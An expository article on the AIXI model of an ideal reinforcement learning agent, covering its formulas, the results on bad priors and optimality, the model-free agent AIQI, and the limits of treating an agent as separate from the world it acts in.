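# AIXI and other agents that see only observations and rewards: what they assume about the world and what follows for safety

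## How the agent works: actions, observations and rewards

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, one that learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The agent starts out knowing almost nothing about its world, receives observations and numerical rewards in response to its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The model combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes the best course of action for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, predicts a sequence of data when the process behind it is unknown. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) used Solomonoff's predictor to supply the probabilities that decision theory requires. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial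 Intelligence* (2005) became the standard treatment.

No computer can run AIXI, so its use is theoretical. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as a useful model of powerful goal-driven AI systems. AIXI's definition fits on one line and leaves very little unspecified, so questions about how such a system would behave, including how it might misbehave, can sometimes be answered with a proof.

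### The interaction loop

The agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, a real number. The reward can be zero in most cycles. In the chess example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The full sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history, and it is the only data the agent has.

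*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) calls this setup implicitly dualistic because it separates the agent from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts in.

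A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or probabilities for it, after any history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. The only restriction on environments is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. The agent and environment are nearly symmetric, except that only the environment gives rewards. Hutter's reason for this exception is that humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and bad, not the other way round.

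### Why histories take the place of states

Neither definition includes the state of the world, meaning how things are at a given time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action (the Markov property). The board game Go nearly fits this model, since the position on the board shows almost everything that matters. Many algorithms also rely on the world being ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake.

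Even a small maze can violate the first of these conditions. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses grid mazes in which the agent perceives only its reward and four bits, which show whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. Many tiles share the same four bits, so the current percept doesn't determine the agent's position. The observation also doesn't distinguish an empty tile from a dispenser, which gives 100 points with some fixed probability. The agent can often work out its position from its history, for example if it started in the top left corner and moved right twice and then down without hitting a wall.

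AIXI treats the complete history as the state. Hutter points out that the model therefore doesn't have to assume the Markov property, full access to the environment, or rules that stay the same over time. The environment may still have a hidden state that the agent never sees. Aslanides notes that one can always suppose an underlying state that obeys the Markov property, as long as it includes enough of the past.

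The agent's history grows with every cycle, so no history occurs twice, and the agent can never look up what happened the last time it was in exactly the same situation. Hutter has in mind a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent could encounter only a tiny fraction of them. It therefore can't learn by counting repeats and needs another way to apply what it has seen to new situations. AIXI uses short programs for this.

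### Value, discounting and the horizon

The agent compares policies by their value $V^\pi_\nu(h)$, the expected sum of future rewards when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$ from history $h$ onwards. Reward is a special case of a utility function, which can score whole histories by any standard.

A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so the definition needs either a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles or a discount. The usual discount multiplies a reward $j$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^j$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. This gives the agent an effective horizon, the distance beyond which rewards hardly count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 299 cycles away carry less than 5% of the total weight.

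Any choice of $m$ or $\gamma$ introduces a time scale that the theory does not justify, and Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. But an agent with no limit can do very badly. In Hutter's example, an agent can take $l$ days of paid holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unpaid work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer it is worth working first. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the agent postpones its holiday forever and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result. Better learning would not help, because this happens even when the agent knows the rules perfectly.

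If the environment $\nu$ is known and the lifetime finite, the best policy follows by working backwards from the end:

$$V^*_\nu(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h a)\,\big[\,r + V^*_\nu(h a e)\,\big]$$

For each possible action, the agent averages the immediate reward $r$ plus the best value obtainable afterwards over the percepts that might follow. It then chooses the action with the highest average. This is standard decision theory, but it is hard to apply here because the agent does not know $\nu$.

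### How the agent weighs its hypotheses

A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment starts with a set of possible environments, called the hypothesis class, and gives each environment $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$. It predicts using the mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. After each percept $e$, it multiplies each candidate's weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, the probability the candidate gave the percept divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Candidates that gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did gain weight, and any candidate that gave it probability zero has zero weight from then on.

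For AIXI the class takes in every environment a program can describe, and the weights depend on program length. The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who proposed in 1965 to define the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string $x$ and a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program,

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

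where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

Solomonoff's universal prior gives an environment with complexity $K$ a weight of $2^{-K}$. This weighting comes from running a universal machine on coin flips instead of a chosen program. A particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, so the chance that the output begins with the string $x$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. Simple explanations contribute the most to the sum, as Occam's razor recommends, but every explanation that fits the data counts.

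An agent might consider just two environments, each producing a stream of bits, with descriptions of 10 and 13 bits. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-13}$, so the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter description. If the shorter description treats every bit as a coin flip, while the longer one predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, each new bit halves those odds.

| Bits seen | Odds, shorter to longer | Probability the mixture gives to the longer program's next bit |
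|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 to 8 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 to 128 | 0.996 |

Three bits of extra length cost exactly three bits of evidence. A single wrong prediction would have eliminated the longer program at once.

Solomonoff proved that the full mixture of infinitely many programs also learns. If a computable process with complexity $K$ generates a sequence of bits, the expected sum of the mixture's squared prediction errors over all time is at most about $0.35K$, plus a constant. For a process with a 1000-bit description, that is roughly 350, so the mixture's probability is off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times in expectation over an infinite future. Hutter extends the convergence result to the case with actions, but only along the history the agent actually produces. It doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about what would have followed from actions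 the agent never tried.

The prior depends on the choice of $U$. Switching to another universal machine changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program with which one machine imitates the other. Because the weights are exponential in complexity, an imitation program of 100 bits can shift the relative weight of two environments by factors like $2^{100}$. In pure prediction, evidence gradually reduces such a bias, but this is not guaranteed for an agent that chooses its own evidence.

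### Probabilities that fall short of one

Some programs generated by coin flips print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. If the output so far is $x$, the probabilities of continuing to $x0$ and to $x1$ therefore add up to less than the probability of reaching $x$. A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

No general method can identify the stalling programs so that they can be deleted, because it would solve the halting problem. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives this as the reason universal AI needs semimeasures. The mixture must be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its values ever more closely from below but cannot, in general, compute how large the remaining error is. No proper probability measure is both lower semicomputable and universal over the computable measures.

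Suppose the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.1 unassigned. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* argues for reading the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies in this cycle, since no further percepts would arrive. The paper supports this reading with a proof that, for an agent maximizing value, the missing probability is equivalent to an explicit death state in which the reward is always 0.

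Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find another reading equally natural. Some hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history, and the missing probability might represent total ignorance about what comes next. They compute expected utility with Choquet integrals, a tool from imprecise probability theory, and recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. The standard agent's behaviour therefore does not show which reading is right. The choice matters for more general utility functions, because the most general expected utilities under the death reading cannot be written as Choquet integrals.

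### The action rule

AIXI is the policy that is optimal in the mixture. For a fixed lifetime $m$, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that plays the part of the environment. $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the sequence of percepts it produces when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
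- The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and also produce the particular future under consideration. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Learning happens here, as the history eliminates programs that contradict it.
- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
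- Each $\sum_{o r}$ adds up over the possible percepts of one cycle, which turns the weights into an average.
- Each $\max_a$ picks the best action for one cycle. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action itself instead of its value.

All the programs $q$ are deterministic, but they can still represent any computable randomness, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Dividing by the total weight would turn the sums into proper expectations, but the formula omits this step because it would not change which action scores highest.

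Maximizing and averaging alternate because the agent sees each cycle's percept before it acts in the next. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and the agent has two cycles left. In the first cycle, A gives 4 points and shows nothing, while B gives no points and lights a lamp. In the second cycle, one button gives 10 points and the other gives 0. Two programs of equal length fit the history so far, so each has weight ½. Under one program, the lamp shines red and A will give the 10 points, while under the other, it shines green and B will give them.

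| First action | Percept | Best second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no light, 4 points | either (expected 5) | 9 expected |
| B | red, 0 points | A | 10 |
| B | green, 0 points | B | 10 |

Pressing A first is worth $4 + \max(\tfrac12\cdot 10,\ \tfrac12\cdot 10) = 9$. Pressing B first is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 10 + \tfrac12\cdot 10 = 10$. Under the rule, the agent therefore presses B first, giving up 4 certain points to find out which button to press next. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, it could not use the lamp, and pressing B first would be worth only 5.

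The formula has no term for curiosity. The agent looks at the lamp because looking raises its expected reward, and small changes are enough to stop it. With only one cycle left, pressing A is worth 4 and looking is worth 0, so the agent presses A. It also presses A if the discount factor is below 0.8. If one program is one bit shorter than the other, their prior weights become ⅔ and ⅓, pressing A first is worth about 10.7, and the agent takes the 4 points without ever looking at the lamp.

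### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

No policy can do best in every environment, because an action that pays in one can be a disaster in another. AIXI's claim concerns an average. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its value in every computable environment, weighted by simplicity and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

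AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, since the score and the agent use the same weights. Hutter also reports a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and strictly better in one. Despite both results, AIXI can perform poorly in the world it is actually in, and Aslanides and colleagues note that with a bad prior its performance can stay poor forever.

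### What a computer can run

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a string's shortest description. A program can find shorter and shorter descriptions, but it cannot verify that it has found the shortest. AIXI has the same problem. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no way to determine when the guesses have settled.

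Hutter's original paper included a bounded version of AIXI, later named AIXI*tl*. It considers every program of up to $l$ bits, runs each for up to $t$ steps per cycle, and acts on the best answer. The difficult part is picking the best answer, which it does using formal proofs. AIXI*tl* is provably at least as good as any other agent within the same bounds, but it takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For programs of 1000 bits, which is less than a paragraph of text, the factor $2^l$ is around $10^{301}$.

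Practical approximations shrink the hypothesis class. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, replaces the set of all programs with a mixture of Markov models with limited memory, and estimates the alternating sums and maxima by sampling possible futures. Hutter reports that this agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without access to the rules. In the mazes used by Aslanides and colleagues, a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile already allows $2^{36}$ layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to hold in memory. One of their solutions was to tell the agent the layout and leave only the dispenser's location unknown. These agents can run because their designers restored some of the assumptions that the theory was meant to remove, by giving MC-AIXI-CTW a short memory and the maze agent a known map.

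Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, keeps no model of the environment. It uses universal induction to predict the return, or future reward, from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes a random one. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum, provided its prior gives positive weight to the true distribution of returns (the "grain of truth" condition). AIQI is the first agent of this model-free kind with such a guarantee, which matters for comparing theory with practice, where model-free methods dominate.

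### AIXI as a theoretical limit

The most prominent recent use of AIXI is as the end point of a scale of AI capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might develop beyond human level. The team works mostly at Google DeepMind and includes both Legg and Hutter. The paper places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) above large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every domain. AIXI is the upper limit, which real systems can approach but never reach.

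AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it corresponds to a language model's architecture and training procedure together. Comparing it with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialized system might beat it on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's performance guarantee applies only as the range of tasks widens towards all computable ones.

Genewein and colleagues also see a resemblance between AIXI and how developers build current systems. Training a large model to predict text from across the internet amounts to compressing that text, and they regard this as a resource-bounded approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Adding search and planning would supply the rest of AIXI's design. They call the arguments for this view neither complete nor conclusive, and they concede that modern AI did not grow mainly out of the theory. They also object that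 the measure, an average over all computable worlds, may not be the right standard for a system that has to be useful in ours. Narrowing the set of worlds would answer this objection but would require strong assumptions about which worlds count.

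## What percepts can and cannot reveal about the world

AIXI's hypotheses are about percepts, so it can learn about the state of the world only through its percepts. Some facts never affect these percepts, whatever the agent does, and others would affect them only after actions it has not tried.

### Worlds the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose an agent gets 1 point each time it presses a button meant to switch on a lamp in a locked room it can't see into. In one possible world the lamp lights, while in another the wire is cut and the room stays dark. Any sequence of actions produces the same percepts with the same probabilities in both worlds. AIXI's framework defines an environment only by these probabilities, so the two worlds are the same environment.

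The agent may still consider two programs, one of 10 bits that leaves out the lamp and one of 12 bits that simulates it. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of the shorter program and never change, because each percept multiplies both weights by the same factor. The odds also don't affect the agent's choices, since both programs predict the same rewards for the same actions. If the designer cares about the lamp, the agent cannot learn from any percept whether the reward stands for the lamp or only for itself.

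Some possible worlds produce different percepts only after actions the agent has not tried. Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of half a point, while the right lever gives a full point in one world and nothing in another. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, its odds between the two worlds stay the same. Pulling the right lever once would show it which world it is in.

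An agent that maximizes expected reward will make that test only if it looks worth the cost. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a case in which the right lever may start paying at some unknown step. The agent gives probability ½ to the lever never paying, ¼ to its paying from the start, and spreads the remaining ¼ over all later starting steps. The discount factor is 0.9, and value is scaled so that half a point in every cycle is worth 0.5. Trying the right lever once at the outset, and returning to the left if it fails, is worth

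$$0.25\cdot 1 + 0.75\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent should explore. But if a pull at step 100 fails, the probability that the lever will ever pay drops to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, and the agent never makes one. If the lever starts paying at step 101, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of time.

### What the agent is certain to learn

The agent is guaranteed to make good predictions about the results of the actions it does take, provided that its hypothesis class contains the true environment. The argument is simplest in a deterministic world. Suppose a program of $K$ bits produces the agent's percepts, so that the mixture assigns it a prior weight of $2^{-K}$. Whenever the agent's best guess about the next percept is wrong, the mixture must have assigned the actual percept a probability of at most ½. Each wrong guess therefore at least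 halves the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole history. Since the true program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to that probability, the agent can make at most $K$ wrong guesses, even over an infinite future.

In a random world, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so the bound applies only to the extra errors Solomonoff's predictor makes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that if the perfect predictor makes $E$ errors on average, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about $1.4K + \sqrt{5.5KE}$ more. With $K = 1000$ and $E$ equal to one million, that is at most about 76,000 extra errors.

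The agent's value estimates also converge. With probability 1, the gap between what the agent expects its policy to earn and what that policy really earns shrinks to zero. Leike proves this result, called on-policy convergence, for every policy and every prior that gives the true environment positive weight. However, even when a computable sequence is fully predictable, the mixture's confidence in the next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

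The condition that the hypothesis class contains the true environment is necessary, because no predictor can learn every sequence. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. For Solomonoff's predictor, this sequence is uncomputable, so it lies outside the class. Leike sees no evidence that our universe lies outside the class, since current physical theories are computable. The condition is harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents as powerful as the learner.

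On-policy convergence covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent's estimate of another policy's value can stay wrong forever. Lasting errors tend to be pessimistic, because the agent avoids options it underrates and gets no evidence about them. When it overrates an option, it tries the option and discovers the error.

Aslanides and colleagues observed this in their grid mazes. Their approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In one 20 × 20 maze it settled at a poor dispenser, although the maze contained a better one. An agent rewarded only for gaining information ignored the dispenser it found and had discovered more than 90% of its maze by cycle 440.

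### The dogmatic prior

An agent that explores can lose much more than a little reward if the world contains traps, which are situations it cannot leave. Even the possibility of a trap can stop an agent from exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to prove a theorem about AIXI. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, the paper constructs a universal prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$.

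The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. It still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it counts as universal. They call the resulting prior dogmatic.

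With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 99% of the total weight is on $\nu$ and 1% on $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two assign the same probabilities to percepts, so the weights don't change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, leaving $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so the weighted average is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as $\xi$ predicts that $\pi$ will earn more than 0.01, and it never gets the evidence against $\nu$ that leaving $\pi$ could provide.

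If the policy $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI can also stay forever at any machine in a row of slot machines, as long as that machine pays something. On-policy convergence still holds in both cases, so AIXI correctly predicts its own poor results.

The theorem requires only a modest change to the prior. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a program for the original universal machine needs 7 extra bits to run on the new one. In pure prediction, 7 extra bits raise the limit on wrong guesses by 7, but for AIXI the damage can last forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that limits the harm from the choice of machine in prediction.

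"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also describes a prior that makes AIXI indifferent to its actions. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, the universal machine can scramble its actions with random bits, so that its percepts during that lifetime do not depend on what it does and every policy is optimal. Leike later added a prior aimed at AIXI*tl*, the bounded version that relies on formal proofs. Under this prior, the proof search never approves any program, so the agent has none to follow.

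These results prove that bad universal priors exist, but not that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would be bad. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their examples unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require short translations to and from a reference machine, but then someone has to choose that machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred weighting from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the weighting he sought does not exist.

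Fear of a later punishment does not affect an agent that cares only about the next reward, and such an agent succeeds at sequence prediction. The Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it considers only ergodic, fully observed worlds and its effective horizon grows without limit.

### Which claims of optimality survive

Before 2015, AIXI's Pareto optimality was part of the case that it is the best possible agent. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including a policy that always takes the same action.

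For the proof, suppose another policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. One can build an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for every policy because the class of all computable environments is large enough to include such an environment for each one.

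The Legg-Hutter intelligence score depends on the choice of universal prior, so it is not an objective measure. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

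A standard that does not depend on the prior is asymptotic optimality. It requires the agent's value to approach the best value achievable from its current history, in every computable environment. The strong form requires the gap itself to vanish, and the weak form requires only that its average over time does. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI meets neither. Three related agents do better by exploring more:

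- Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts optimally for it over an effective horizon, and draws again. Faced with the dogmatic prior above, it would ignore the threat in about one draw in a hundred.
- BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. The threshold falls over time.
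- Inq also explores for information, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

| Standard | AIXI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes, all of them |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | yes, under its own prior | any computable policy comes close under some prior |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | no | Thompson sampling and BayesExp |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | no | Inq, under suitable discounting |
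| Total loss that grows more slowly than time | not in general | Thompson sampling, if the agent can recover from every mistake |

Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but they relied on a proof about deterministic policies. That proof does not cover Inq, a later agent that acts partly at random.

AIXI still has its defining property, the highest average reward under its own prior, and Genewein and colleagues continue to rely on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

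### The danger of exploring everything

Making AIXI explore more carries its own risk. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent, in their sense, no longer has any recurring opportunity to cause its own destruction. In the real world this would be a severe loss of ability, since a person can do serious harm with even a pen.

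The proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. Some computable environment then matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can never stop trying. If opportunities to destroy itself keep recurring, each with at least some fixed chance of success, the agent eventually destroys itself. The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, but the conclusion holds for all three agents above even without this assumption.

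An agent that falls into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, because the standard compares it with the best policy from its present position, and in a trap every policy does equally badly. Aslanides therefore advises treating the standard with some skepticism. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions that it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues go further and consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. Whether AIXI's caution is a defect depends on whether the dangers it avoids are real, which the agent cannot check without taking the risk.

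Thorough exploration does not always work well in practice either. In the maze experiments, Thompson sampling usually did worse than the AIXI approximation. It would pick one possible location for the dispenser, go there and wait, but it could plan only six steps ahead, so it could not plan a route to locations farther away than that.

### An agent that predicts returns instead of percepts

All these agents predict percepts except AIQI, the model-free agent of Kim and Lee. For each available action, its Bayesian mixture of predictors gives probabilities only for the return, here the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles.

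The return from an action is known only $H$ cycles later, so the latest returns are always missing from the record. Kim and Lee solve this problem by using $N$ predictors in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each predictor handles every $N$th cycle, so the return from its previous turn is complete when its next turn comes. Kim and Lee also round each return down to one of $M$ levels.

The proof that AIQI approaches the optimum gives concrete settings. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough for AIQI to look 66 cycles ahead, use 1000 levels and 104 predictors, and take one action in a thousand at random. With probability 1, AIQI's value then eventually stays within 0.1 of the best value achievable from its current history. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below ¼ in every computable environment.

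The guarantee depends on AIQI's random actions. Because AIQI never completely stops trying any option, a bad prior can only delay its learning, whereas the dogmatic prior stops AIXI from learning. The rate of random action never falls to zero, so AIQI gets only to within a margin of the optimum.

The theorem's other condition, a grain of truth, is hard to meet because AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which in turn depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee meet it with reflective oracles, idealized devices that can answer questions about programs that refer to themselves.

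AIQI has no protection against traps. If the agent has two actions and chooses between them at random in one cycle out of a thousand, it has at least a 1 in 2000 chance in every cycle of taking an action that leads straight into a trap. If that action remains available, the agent will take it within about 2000 cycles on average. The theorem still holds afterwards, because the agent can do no better inside the trap.

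AIQI also learns less than AIXI from a history that another policy produced. Such a history shows how much reward follows each action when the other policy makes all the later choices. This may be poor evidence of the reward that would follow if AIQI made those choices. Hutter proved that if any policy can approach the optimum using such a history, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in the same situation, even if it only has to come within a small margin of the optimum.

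## The assumption that the agent stands outside the world

AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the agent receives percepts, sends out actions, and has no other contact with the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that in such a dualistic model the environment receives no information about the agent apart from its actions. They consider the model accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is less accurate for a robot, whose computer can overheat and whose code people can read or change.

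### Five claims in one formula

The dualistic assumption combines five claims, which enter the theory at different points. They are easiest to find in the value formula, with the agent's mixture of hypotheses $\xi$ in place of a known environment:

$$V^*_\xi(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e \mid h a)\,\big[\,r + V^*_\xi(h a e)\,\big]$$

| Claim | Where it enters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The channels are fixed | One action $a$ and one percept $e$ alternate forever, always from the same two sets | New sensors, cut cables, information that leaks past the percepts |
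| Nothing can overwrite the policy | $V^*_\xi(hae)$ supposes that the agent will again pick the best action in every later cycle | Changes to the agent's code, faults that replace its actions |
| The environment responds to actions, not to the policy | $\xi(e \mid ha)$ has no term for the policy $\pi$ or its probabilities | People and machines that predict the agent |
| Computation is free and has no physical effects | Finding the maximum costs nothing, and the next cycle waits until the agent has found it | Delay, energy use, heat |
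| The agent need not appear in its own hypothesis class | $\xi$ predicts percepts and takes the actions as given | Worlds that contain the agent or an equally powerful one |

A model can drop one of these claims and keep the others. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) center their account of dualism on the claim about overwriting. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

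None of the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class can contain a working copy of AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. This is harmless in a world without such copies, since AIXI only has to predict its percepts. For worlds that do contain copies, reflective oracles can remove the difference in computability between the agent and its environments.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known account of what dualism leaves out. It contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so to him the game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. AIXI is a formal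 model of an agent like Alexei, who never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

Alexei can choose an action by comparing the outputs of his function for different inputs. Emmy has no such function, because she lives inside the world she is trying to change and her action is a fact about that world. Since she takes only one action, it isn't clear what it means to say that it was better than the ones she didn't take.

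Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for agents like Emmy:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. If the world also contains a robot that runs the same code and has had the same experiences, she may be choosing for both robots or only for herself, depending on where she draws the boundary.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone the whole class that a Bayesian agent needs.
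- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and needs some way to make sure that the improved version keeps her goals.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world. A process she starts in order to solve a subproblem, such as making money, may begin to work against her larger aim.

The complications overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than she is can contain copies of her, which make her input and output channels less clearly defined.

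None of this proves that a system resembling AIXI would fail. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI partly for contrast. They believe they understand how Alexei works, and they want the same kind of understanding of Emmy. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that this is a very demanding standard. In his view, a rigorous theory of embedded agents would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligence, with only alignment left to solve.

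### When the world responds to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the environment responds to more than the agent's actions. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

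In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause, and since the money is already in place, it recommends taking both. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored two boxes and 21.3% favored one. A dualistic agent needs a single probability for each percept given each action, but the two theories give different probabilities here.

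AIXI's framework can represent some versions of the problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts the action itself with 90% accuracy, and the agent can't evade the forecast by randomizing. The situation can then be modeled as an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays $900,000 on average and taking both pays $101,000. AIXI's class of environments includes this one, and if AIXI came to assign it high probability, it would take one box.

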